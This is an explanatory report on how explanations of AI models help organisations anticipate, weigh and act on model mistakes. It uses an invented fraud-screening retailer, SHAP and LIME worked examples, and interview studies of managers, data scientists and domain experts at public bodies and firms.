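# Using explanations of AI models to anticipate, weigh and act on their mistakes in organisational decisions

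## Models, mistakes and explanations: the basic ideas

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that develops ways to show why an AI model produces its outputs. This matters to organisations because they act on those outputs. Banks use models to score loan applicants, city governments to choose buildings to inspect, and hospitals to screen patients, and some of those outputs are wrong. A manager who knows what a model relies on may be able to anticipate where it will fail, work out who would be harmed, and decide when people should step in. Experiments on whether explanations help with this have had mixed results, which depend a good deal on the type of mistake and the type of explanation people are given.

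### From data to a decision

In this report, a model is a program that has learned from past cases to estimate something about a new one. For example, an invented online retailer uses a model to screen card payments for fraud. For each payment, its system collects the amount, the delivery address, the internet connection the order came from and the age of the customer's account. The model uses these data to produce a score, its estimate of the probability that the payment is fraudulent. The system holds payments that score at or above a threshold of 30% and lets the rest through. A reviewer then releases or refuses each held payment, and so can override the model. A manager chose the threshold, wrote the reviewers' instructions and is responsible for the results.

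Real retailers work much like this. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a retailer whose analysts accept or decline the payments the model is unsure about. They see the score and an explanation of it, along with details such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), the merchant's analysts received payments that scored between 500 and 617 on the company's scale.

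The same chain exists outside commerce. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a call worker sees a model's score, from 1 to 20, for a child's risk of removal from the home and decides whether to open an investigation. If the score is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

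Such a system includes thresholds, blocklists and other business rules as well as the model, so a bad rule can lead to a bad decision even when the model's score is sound. If the retailer has a rule that refuses every order to a certain postcode, no explanation of the model will reveal it.

The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a genuine payment that it holds, and a false negative is a fraudulent payment that it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but holds up more honest customers, and raising it does the reverse. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing a mix of the two errors, and the costs of those errors are calculated separately.

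When the thing sought is rare, even a useful model produces a lot of false positives. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that picks homes for lead inspection. If 5% of all homes have a lead hazard and 30% of the model's picks do, the model is six times better than random choice, but 70% of its picks are false positives. In a town of 10,000 homes, inspecting the model's top 1,000 picks would find 300 of the 500 homes with hazards and miss the other 200, while 700 of the inspected homes would be safe.

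### Where mistakes come from

Wrong scores have different origins, which call for different repairs. The simplest origin is wrong input data. The retailer's system might look up a connection in an outdated table and record it as foreign when it was domestic. In Allegheny County, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the hotline's staff saw misestimated scores. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, which may be why the county discovered the fault only some time after the tool went into use. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that such faults are not uncommon, though organisations are rarely open about them.

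A model can also learn a pattern that held only in its training data, the past cases it learned from. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It sorted 94% of the test messages correctly, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test could not reveal this problem because the test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern.

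Leakage is a related fault in which the training data contain information that the model will not have when it makes a decision. If the retailer's old records include a "refund issued" field, which staff fill in only after they discover a fraud, the model will perform very well in testing but poorly at the checkout.

Sometimes the pattern was real but stopped holding. If the retailer starts to sell abroad, foreign connections, once a fair sign of fraud, may now mostly come from new customers. Fraudsters also change their habits, and explanations can help them do so faster. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a card company that reveals why it flagged a payment, such as the amount being exactly $500, and so teaches fraudsters to avoid round amounts.

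Other mistakes come from facts missing from the model's data. The Allegheny call worker hears the call, but the score is based on administrative records. The retailer's customer may have told the help desk last week that she was moving to Portugal, but the model has no record of it.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for facts about people's lives that prediction models miss. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey variables collected up to age nine. The best attempt scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for every child and 1 means perfect prediction. The team then interviewed 40 of the families. One girl had done much better than predicted. When she was small, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every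 morning, which the survey had not recorded. Another girl had chosen the lowest of four survey answers, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother, which had involved physical fights and calls to the police.

The target is the outcome a model learns to predict. The retailer wants to predict fraud, but its records contain chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reversed after the cardholder disputed them. Some customers dispute purchases they did make, and some fraud goes unnoticed. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that, in the simple case of linear regression, learning from a stand-in outcome like this can systematically distort predictions.

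Even when the target is well chosen, individual cases can be labelled wrongly. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) distinguishes cases that nobody identified from cases that carry the wrong label, and a model can learn false patterns from either kind. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues found in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) that standard methods for handling wrong labels can produce a model that performs well across a population but subjects individuals to a "lottery of mistakes".

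What remains is chance. Picture 100 payments that look identical to the model, 40 of them fraudulent. The best score it can give any of them is 40%. With a threshold of 30% the system holds all 100 and is wrong about 60, through no flaw in the model. Lundberg and colleagues split a model's average squared error accordingly:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variance of outcomes among cases with the same inputs. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those cases. For the 100 payments, where the true fraud rate is 40%, the irreducible error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, counting a fraud as 1 and a genuine payment as 0. If the model predicts 55% for them, the learning error is 0.15² = 0.0225. A prediction that is off by 15 percentage points therefore adds less than a tenth to the irreducible error.

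Whether error is irreducible depends on the data and methods available, though. Suppose the retailer begins to record whether the customer has used the same device before, and this splits the 100 payments into 50 with 5 frauds and 50 with 35. The variance is now 0.09 in one group and 0.21 in the other, an average of 0.15, down from 0.24. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that, for this reason, we can call an outcome hard to predict with current data and methods, but not unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that one would have to rule out uninformative or missing inputs, a badly specified target, too few training cases and too narrow a choice of models before blaming chance. A manager looking at a run of wrong scores can rarely do all of that, and so may not know whether to buy better data, retrain the model or accept the errors.

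### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information about why a model gave an output, or about how it works in general. A global explanation covers all cases. It might show that the retailer's model relied most on the amount over a year of payments. A local explanation covers one output. It might show that a payment scored 40% because of its delivery address and its connection, and that the amount hardly mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an input can matter a great deal globally and very little in a particular case, or vice versa. Reviewers use the explanation of a single payment to decide whether to accept its score, so a manager's overview of the model is a poor substitute.

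Some models need no separate explanation. Anyone can read a short decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call such models inherently interpretable in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators. These models are interpretable only while they stay small. The paper cites an estimate that people can follow about seven rules, and most readers also can't follow a linear formula with hundreds of inputs.

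The merchant with the 500–617 band used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is far too complex for a person to read. Such models are explained afterwards, or post hoc, by a second program that probes the finished model and describes how it behaves. That description can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model relied on. Martens and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation, in which a credit decision is attributed to "employment stability" although the model never used it.

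Explanations also differ in form. Here is how the main ones might look at the retailer:

| Kind | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A share of the output for each input | New delivery address: 14 points. Foreign connection: 16 points |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change to the inputs that would change the output | With the customer's usual address the score would have been 15%, and the payment would have gone through |
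| Similar examples | Past cases that resemble this one | Of the ten most similar past payments, four were fraudulent |
| Heatmap | Shading over the parts of an image that weighed most | On a photographed identity card, shading over the date of birth |
| Text | A sentence or two in ordinary language | The order comes from abroad and goes to an address this customer has not used before |

More than one explanation of the same output can be correct, so someone has to choose which to show. For example, if a domestic connection would have lowered the score to 12.5%, then "with a domestic connection the payment would have gone through" is as true as the counterfactual in the table.

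### Dividing a score among its inputs

The attribution in the table is a set of Shapley values, a method from the theory of cooperative games for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The calculation needs four figures. With nothing known about a payment, the expected score is the model's average, 10%. With only "new delivery address" known it is 18%, with only "foreign connection" 20%, and with both 40%. Two inputs can arrive in two orders, and each gets the average of what it adds:

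| Order | Address adds | Connection adds |
|---|---|---|
| Address first | 18 − 10 = 8 | 40 − 18 = 22 |
| Connection first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 14 | 16 |

The shares sum to 30 points, the whole rise from 10% to 40%. The address alone adds 8 points and the connection alone adds 10. The other 12 appear only when the two occur together, and the averaging splits them equally between the two inputs. So "14 points for the address" does not mean the score would drop by 14 points with a different address. In the counterfactual above, switching to the usual address lowers the score from 40% to 15%, a drop of 25 points.

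For M inputs, the share of input i is a weighted sum over every set S of the other inputs:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With two inputs, both weights are one half, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed this division for models in general under the name SHAP. They showed that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The shares and the starting value must sum to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

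Exact SHAP values are hard to compute. The number of sets doubles with every input, so 20 inputs give more than a million, and most programs use only a sample of the sets. Most models also cannot run with an input missing. The 18% for a new address was therefore an average over foreign and domestic connections. The retailer's model gives 40% to a new address with a foreign connection and 12.5% to one with a domestic connection. If one payment in five comes over a foreign connection, the average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 18%.

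But one in five is the rate among all payments. If half the payments to *new addresses* come over foreign connections, the figure should be 26.25%. A common shortcut uses the overall rate anyway, which assumes that the inputs are independent of each other. A SHAP chart on a reviewer's screen is therefore usually an estimate, and Martens and colleagues warn that different inputs can come out as important in two runs with different random samples.

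LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model near one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Where the model is not linear, the formula does not match it exactly. An equally weighted fit to the retailer's four figures starts at 7%, adds 14 points for the address and 16 for the connection, and arrives at 37% for a payment that the model scored at 40%. LIME's weighting can shrink such gaps, but Lundberg and Lee showed that with its usual settings the shares need not add up to the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user.

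### Accurate explanations of wrong outputs

Suppose the payment that scored 40% came from the customer who moved to Portugal. She ordered from her new home with her own card, so holding the payment is a false positive. The attribution is still fully accurate, because the address and the connection did raise the model's score. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", which people easily confuse. An explanation of a model addresses the first question. It describes the model but doesn't show whether the model is right about the world.

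This holds whatever the source of the mistake. If the lookup table was out of date, a faithful attribution still assigns 16 points to a foreign connection that never existed. If the model learned from chargebacks, the explanation gives the reasons for predicting a chargeback. If the mistake is due to chance, as with the 100 look-alike payments, the inputs are identical, so a faithful explanation is the same for the 40 frauds as for the 60 honest purchases and can't be used to tell them apart.

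To find an error, then, a reader has to compare the explanation with something the model lacks, such as the customer's call to the help desk or the knowledge that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. In *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, a thesis on Dutch public bodies, Rajiv (2023) cautions that explaining a model does not in itself prevent wrong decisions. It can help people see when, why and how they happen, and gives them the chance to withdraw a decision or redesign the system.

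## Settling who needs an explanation and for which decision

Interviews at organisations that use AI suggest that explanations mostly go to engineers. Staff who handle cases get some and often ignore them. Managers, who can change a model or stop it, get very few.

### Two Dutch public bodies

Rajiv's thesis examines what managers want at the Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate and the Immigration and Naturalisation Service, which were both developing models to support their supervisory work. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Rajiv interviewed five managers, seven data scientists and four domain experts (inspectors and similar staff who would use a model's output on their cases). Rajiv also sat in on two meetings, followed a domain expert through a working day and read confidential internal documents. The thesis calls the organisations A and B and doesn't reveal which is which.

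Managers at B said they wanted explanations because they had to answer for the model, describe it to other managers and to the public, and understand the biases in its data. Rajiv adds that explanations enable them to "estimate or act upon" potential mistakes in a process that includes AI. This phrase is Rajiv's summary, and the remark quoted to support it is narrower. One manager said that even after making a mistake, "I need to at least be able to explain why I did it". This manager wanted to account for a mistake that had already happened. Estimating mistakes in advance requires other information, such as how often the model errs and in which cases. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that managers want to justify what they did than that they can use explanations to anticipate mistakes.

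Rajiv places the managers' reason under "impact assessment, control and accountability", one of five purposes of explanation that the thesis takes from earlier literature and the one it assigns to managers. An impact assessment estimates whom a system's mistakes would affect and how badly, and some organisations carry it out as a formal procedure. The three belong together because a manager needs to know where a system could do harm in order to control it, and who was responsible for which part in order to hold anyone to account. The other purposes are improving the model (for data scientists), improving decisions (for domain experts), contesting decisions (for the people affected) and learning (for everyone). Rajiv found that the purposes overlap in practice. Knowing a model's biases, for example, serves the first three groups.

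The managers had little help, though. Four of the five cared more about the process around a model, or its impact, than about exactly how it worked. One said that learning which variables are important is nice, "but you still do not know what it means". Yet they did not always know where to start in assessing the impact. When Rajiv asked whether anyone used an explanation method for managers, everyone said no.

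Several interviewees thought that managers did not need that level of detail. They were probably right about SHAP charts, but nobody had offered managers anything else. One data scientist admitted never having thought about explanations for managers. Another had asked managers what they needed and suspected that they did not yet know.

Two remarks by data scientists suggest an answer. One thought managers might want to see trade-offs, such as which kinds of output the model would have produced more often if the team had built it differently. The other described review meetings where the team discussed whether to minimise false positives. That choice greatly affects how the system treats people, but the discussion was so technical that managers and domain experts could hardly take part. At the invented retailer, the equivalent would be leaving the 30% threshold to the engineers because nobody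 had told the manager how it affects honest customers.

### Dashboards that few people used

B did have a dashboard that used SHAP values to explain the model to domain experts. An earlier student project there had found that SHAP charts suited data scientists better than domain experts, so the designers combined charts with text and consulted a few domain experts. The dashboard still saw little use. The data scientists had assumed a scatter plot was self-explanatory, but learned that their colleagues could not understand it. One data scientist said that an ordinary reader of the SHAP scores cannot tell a positive correlation from a negative one.

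Difficulty can't be the whole reason. The team had also built a dashboard for data scientists, who understood SHAP well but rarely used the dashboard because running the code themselves was quicker. Domain experts had a similar complaint about their tools, because they often had to decide fast and already had several information systems to use. When asked what further information would help, one of them begged not to be given any more.

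The domain experts asked for something more modest. One said that a driver doesn't need to understand a car, but that interpreting the result still required knowing what data went into the model. That fits the kinds of mistake an inspector can catch, since someone who knows the case can notice an outdated record or a missing fact in a plain list of inputs without knowing how the model weighed them. Another domain expert wanted to compare results with and without the model, which requires a test of its performance rather than an explanation.

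One data scientist worried that explanations made matters worse by reinforcing confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a view one already holds. Rajiv's interviews can't show whether this is true, because they didn't measure how people decided with and without explanations.

They have other limits as well. This is one master's thesis, with five managers of different ranks. Thirteen of the 16 interviews took place at B, and A did not knowingly use explanation methods. Most of the systems had not got beyond a pilot, so the managers were largely describing what they hoped explanations would do. Nobody could cite a series of errors that an explanation had helped to catch. The study did not include the people whom the decisions would affect. The thesis shows how a gap between managers and explanations can arise, but not how common that gap is.

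### Who gets explanations elsewhere

An earlier and broader study, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), found much the same gap. It drew on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. The other 30 or so, about a third of them executives, described how their organisations had used explanations.

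Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers were the most common readers of explanations and that feature attribution was the most common method. Engineers used it mainly to check a model before release. Of the eight uses the study lists, five served engineers and three served people who judge cases: loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Executives appear mostly as the people who asked for explainability. One research scientist said that higher-ups had promoted it strongly, and in some places it had become a formality. Organisations generally lacked a framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation.

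None of the people interviewed had used a global explanation in practice, though a few had studied such methods in research. This matters particularly for managers. The head of a loan department is responsible for thousands of decisions, and can learn little from the reasons for one decision about where the model generally goes wrong.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that explanations stayed with the engineers in part because they often clashed with what domain experts believed. Some of these clashes arose because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Many organisations wanted to reduce such clashes before showing explanations to anyone else. Correcting the model to do this benefits everyone, but engineers who instead pick whichever explanation the experts find most agreeable lose a useful warning that the model or the expert may be wrong on that case.

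Most of the organisations in that second set of interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most. The study is also six years old. Newer interviews suggest that some of the confusion remains. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that practitioners who build language-processing systems still lacked an agreed definition of explainability and found it hard to judge whether an explanation was good. Martens and colleagues partly blame researchers, who in their view have followed their own interests more than users' needs.

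Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), an account from manufacturing, is more specific about some roles. Siemens interviewed 36 people for it, 21 of them its own staff and eight of them managers. Developers wanted explanations for debugging and testing. Domain experts wanted to understand the overall logic, and service technicians wanted to know how certain the model was and what had caused an alarm. The paper's only conclusion about managers and other decision makers is that they need to be better informed about explainable AI. Siemens sells industrial AI and has an interest in the demand for it, but although it interviewed eight managers, the paper gives no clear idea of what they would do with an explanation.

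Financial firms have had more reason to think about this, because regulators ask them to justify their models. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees put accuracy and compliance with the rules first, and saw a system that lacked them as a liability however transparent it was. Cost and speed then limited what was practical. Ease of understanding influenced whether staff trusted a tool, used it and could defend its results.

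On this account, a good explanation does not make up for a model that is often wrong. Explanations also serve two purposes that can conflict. A bank employee may need one to defend a refusal to a client or an auditor, or to find out whether the refusal was a mistake. A fluent, plausible reason works well as a defence even when the refusal was wrong, and it may discourage the employee from checking.

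### Three systems in which people used explanations

*Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) describes three more encouraging cases: a state revenue agency's model for predicting who would fall behind on land tax, a hospital's model for detecting signs of sepsis in emergency patients, and a conglomerate's model for checking its contractors' safety documents. People did much of the explaining to each other. Tax collectors told data scientists what several late payments in a row usually mean, and the data scientists told the collectors how the model worked and where its limits were. A business architect on the tax project warned them, for instance, that even a 90% probability of debt must not trigger a letter without human input.

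The contractor system is the clearest example of an explanation that a reviewer can act on. The conglomerate had to vet about 80,000 new contractors a year against a set of safety criteria. For each criterion, the screen shows in blue or red whether the document meets it, with a probability and the words that led the model to its result. The reviewer can open the original document and read the passage, then accept the result, override it or investigate further. Overrides and comments go back to the data scientists, who use them to retrain the model.

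This works because the reviewer can check the evidence. If the model has misread a sentence about electrical isolation, the reviewer can read that sentence. Explanations also exposed human errors there. A safety expert who had written the criteria disagreed with an early version of the model, then reread the passage a data scientist pointed out and admitted the mistake. The retailer's reviewer is in a weaker position because the payment data doesn't show that the customer has moved to Portugal, so an explanation can only suggest where to look.

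In the tax project, an explanation led the agency to change a rule for a whole group. Some taxpayers under 35 had not paid despite repeated letters, and the data showed that the agency had never contacted them digitally. Staff realised that these people might be willing to pay but had not updated their postal addresses, so the agency switched to email. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that more of them then paid on time, though they give no figure. A collector looking at one debtor's score could not have made that change, because it required authority over how the agency contacts people.

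The plan at the hospital assumed that nurses regularly walked round the waiting area to look for patients who were getting worse. The team's most important discovery during development was that the nurses were too busy to do this. Anyone who had counted on those rounds to catch patients the model missed would have been wrong, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would not have revealed the problem.

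The study draws on 15 interviews with 11 people, several of whom had built the systems or managed the projects. The hospital model had only completed a pilot, and the study does not count how many wrong outputs reviewers caught or let through. All three organisations had a say in how their models were developed, whereas a firm that buys a finished product may not be able to ask for highlighted passages or a retraining loop. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that even where the tools exist, staff need time to use them and colleagues with other expertise to consult.

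### Five uses and the decisions behind them

The contractor reviewer, the tax agency and the engineers in the earlier interviews all used explanations, but for different decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues sort such decisions into five uses, drawing on experience with more than a hundred public-policy projects. Their running example is a model that police departments use to find officers at risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, and then offer those officers counselling or change their duties.

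| Use | Who uses the explanation | In the police example |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Developers | They find that the model relies on a case status that investigators settle long after the incident, a form of leakage |
| Building trust and adoption | Policymakers, regulators and staff | A senior officer sees which factors raise the scores and judges whether they are reasonable |
| Deciding whether to intervene | Staff who act on the output | Internal affairs accepts or overrides the model's selection of an officer |
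| Choosing the intervention | Staff who act on the output | Frequent high-stress call-outs suggest a change of duties |
| Recourse | The person affected | The officer disputes wrong data, or learns what would lower the score |

Only some of these uses are about mistakes. Debugging finds faults that affect many cases, while a reviewer deciding whether to intervene might catch a single wrong output. Recourse can also reveal an error, but only after the decision has reached the person it harms. People choosing an intervention take the output as given, and they risk mistaking a predictor for a cause. If high-stress call-outs raise an officer's score, reducing them wouldn't necessarily make an incident less likely.

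Amarasinghe and colleagues place senior decision makers under trust and adoption. This is awkward because an explanation that makes a manager suspicious of a model has failed if the aim is adoption, even though it may be the most useful one the manager sees for preventing harm. The category does include judging whether the model is reasonable, which is worth keeping. But the list has no separate entry for estimating what a model's mistakes would do to people, which is where Rajiv's managers were stuck. It sets out what each kind of reader would need explanations to do, without proving that explanations succeed at any of the five uses.

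### Working back from the decision

All this suggests choosing the explanation last. An organisation can work through five questions in order:

1. **What is the decision?** "Understanding the model" is too vague. "Release or refuse this payment" is a decision.
2. **Who takes it?** Name a role, and check that the person in it really does decide.
3. **Which mistake does that person fear?** A reviewer may worry about insulting a good customer, and a manager about doing so every day to the same kind of customer.
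4. **What can that person do about it?** If the answer is nothing, the explanation is going to the wrong person or the person needs more authority.
5. **What is the least information that could change the action?** Imagine the information coming out one way and then the other. If the person would do the same in both cases, leave it out.

The payment that scored 40% got 14 points for the new address and 16 for the foreign connection. A reviewer who saw those two reasons would check the customer's help-desk notes for a recent move. If the amount had been the main reason, the reviewer would have checked past purchases instead. The names of the inputs therefore affect what the reviewer does, but the screen can leave out the exact points because nobody would act differently if the two numbers were swapped.

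Here are the answers for three people at the retailer:

| | Reviewer | Team manager | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or refuse one held payment | Keep or change the threshold and the reviewers' instructions | Keep, restrict or withdraw the model |
| Mistake feared | Refusing an honest customer, or releasing a fraud | The same error recurring in one kind of payment | Harm to customers, or missed fraud, on a scale that makes the model not worth using |
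| Actions available | Release, refuse, call the customer or escalate | Change the instructions, send some payments to senior staff, ask for a repair | Pay for a repair, limit the model to some payments, or stop it |
| Least information | The inputs that raised the score most, their values, and the customer's recent contacts with the firm | For each main reason for a high score, how many frauds the scores predicted and how many there were | Honest customers held and frauds missed each month, the group worst affected, the cause, and whether the team can repair it |

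The team manager's information comes from many local explanations added together. Suppose that in one month the foreign connection had the largest share in 200 held payments, with an average score of 40%. If the model is working properly, the manager should expect 0.4 × 200 = 80 frauds and 120 false positives. If reviewers contact the cardholders and confirm only 20 frauds, there are 180 false positives, 60 more than expected, and the model is probably giving foreign connections too much weight. The manager can then tell reviewers to call these customers before refusing a payment, and can ask the data scientists to investigate. The manager would have no reason to do either if the reviewers had confirmed 78 frauds. The chart for any one of the 200 payments would look the same in both cases.

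The executive mostly needs a count of errors, which is not an explanation. But the count doesn't show what causes the errors, and the executive needs that explanation to choose a remedy. If the excess false positives come from an outdated table of internet connections, the team can replace the table and keep the model. If they come from training on chargebacks, the team has to find a better record of fraud to fix the problem, and the executive may prefer to restrict the model in the meantime.

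Filling in such a table may also show that nobody holds one of the roles. Rotterdam used a model to select welfare recipients for re-examination, and the city's court of audit found that the city had not clearly assigned responsibility for the complete system. The model never officially left its pilot stage, yet the city used it to launch 22% of its fraud investigations in 2019, so these questions matter during a pilot too. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) identifies five types of hazard in the system, based on public documents and the published code and data. It considers what explanations could have done about each type, on the most optimistic view of how well they work, and concludes that explanations may often deal with only a small fraction of the hazards. Several of the major hazards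 in Rotterdam would have remained even if the city had used a model simple enough for anyone to read.

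## Finding where a model is likely to fail before it is used

A team can find many of a model's faults before anyone acts on its outputs, while a repair is still fairly cheap and nobody has come to harm. The search has five steps:

1. List the inputs that influence the model most across all cases.
2. Ask people who know the work which of these inputs should not matter, and which would still be unknown at the time of the decision.
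3. Test each suspicion by altering the input, or by removing it and retraining the model.
4. Measure how often the model errs in each group of people and each type of case.
5. Record the conditions in which staff should not use the model.

Explanations matter mostly in the first two steps, where they give people something to be suspicious of. Confirming a suspicion takes a test.

### Leakage and shortcuts in a list of inputs

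For data in a table, like the retailer's, the list often comes from Shapley values. The team takes an input's Shapley value for each of thousands of payments, drops the signs, and averages the results. Suppose a foreign connection adds 16 points to one payment's score, and a domestic connection takes 4 points off each of four others. The average with signs is zero, which makes the connection seem irrelevant, but the average without them is (16 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 6.4 points.

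Imagine that the retailer has built a new version of its fraud model, and that its fraud analysts comment on the list:

| Input | Average share | Analysts' comment |
|---|---|---|
| Refund issued | 9 points | Staff fill this in after they discover a fraud |
| Foreign connection | 6.4 points | Plausible |
| Phone number missing | 5 points | No idea why this would matter |
| Amount | 4 points | Plausible |

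The refund field is a leak, and so is the case status in Amarasinghe and colleagues' police example. An explanation would show that the case status is important when its value is related to the investigators' later decision, which should alert a developer or a police expert.

Leaks of this kind are fairly easy to spot, since an input that contains the answer tends to come near the top of the list. But some leaks don't appear in the list. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn about the common practice of dividing past cases at random into training and test sets. If the retailer does this with three years of payments, the model learns from payments made after the ones in the test. The test then overstates how well the model will perform, even though no input looks suspicious. The remedy is to train on earlier cases and test on later ones.

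To test the refund field, the retailer can rebuild each old record as it stood at the moment of payment, with the field empty. Suppose the model caught 90 of 100 frauds in the completed records but catches only 55 in the rebuilt ones. The retailer could have expected the lower figure at the checkout. The team then removes the field and retrains the model on the other inputs, and the new model catches 65. The date on which staff filled in the field proves the leakage. A fall in performance after removing a field would not prove it by itself, because removing a legitimate input can have the same effect.

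The missing phone number is a shortcut, a pattern that merely accompanied the right answer in the training data. Most of the confirmed frauds came from an investigators' file that had no column for phone numbers, so a missing number showed which file a record came from. To measure how much the model relies on it, the team takes 1,000 payments that the model lets through, deletes the phone numbers and scores the payments again. If 400 now score above the threshold, the retailer would have been holding honest customers' payments because they gave no phone number.

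Hospitals have had the same problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.)

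Ordinary tests can miss shortcuts, as happened with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. In some of the image collections that Delzer and Bender built, a misleading feature appeared in 98% of the images in one class and 2% of those in the other. A model that used only this feature would be right 98% of the time on test images with the same pattern. If the feature were equally common in both classes, the model would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

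### One shortcut from discovery to repair

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of finding and repairing a shortcut. One of the models it examines, based on the language model BERT, classifies online comments as toxic or harmless. In its training data, comments that mentioned certain demographic groups were more often toxic, and the model had learned to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. It could therefore flag a harmless comment just for naming one of those groups.

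They started by giving another language model 5,000 training comments without their labels and asking it to write each recurring surface pattern it found as a small program that returns true or false for any comment. They kept the patterns that had a statistically reliable link with a label in one part of the data and again in another. Ten patterns remained, six of which contained words for demographic groups. The search found six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the data, but missed "male" and "female".

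A link between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't show that the model uses the pattern, so a separate test checked whether it does. One language model rewrote comments to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second checked the rewrites. For all ten patterns, the toxicity model gave the associated label a lower probability after the rewrite than before. Rewrites often removed several patterns together, so the effect of each one alone may be smaller.

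It is worth testing whether a model relies on a pattern found in the data. In another task, judging how two sentences relate, one pattern raised the odds of a particular label tenfold, yet neither of the two models tested relied on it. A team that looked only at the data would have spent time fixing a fault that the models did not have.

To repair the toxicity model, they retrained its last layer on a balanced selection of comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments both with and without each pattern, so that naming a group no longer predicted the label. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of the eight groups, giving 16 categories. Accuracy in the worst category rose from 59% to 72%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier project that used people's labels to balance the data reached 70% in the worst category.

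The repaired model still gets 28% of the comments in its worst category wrong. Repairs can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With a different repair method, Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns did better than single-word patterns on harmless comments about all eight groups, but worse on toxic comments about all eight. Someone therefore has to decide whether it is worse to silence people who mention a group or to let abuse of that group through.

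### Faults that nobody suspects

The retailer's analysts could question "phone number missing" because the input had a name. Explanations of image models are harder to question because a heatmap only shades pixels, so the viewer has to work out what they represent and whether they should matter.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image models to see whether attribution heatmaps would reveal them. For one model, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model learned to rely on the backgrounds, classifying them with 97% accuracy even with no animal present, and the heatmaps highlighted the background. In another test, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much like the one from a model that had learned the correct label. This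 is unsurprising, since a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on, and a wrong label doesn't change where the animal is.

In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold models for recognising dog breeds. They saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated how willing they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, and some testers still recommended it. Testers rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They might not have noticed such errors on a task they knew nothing about.

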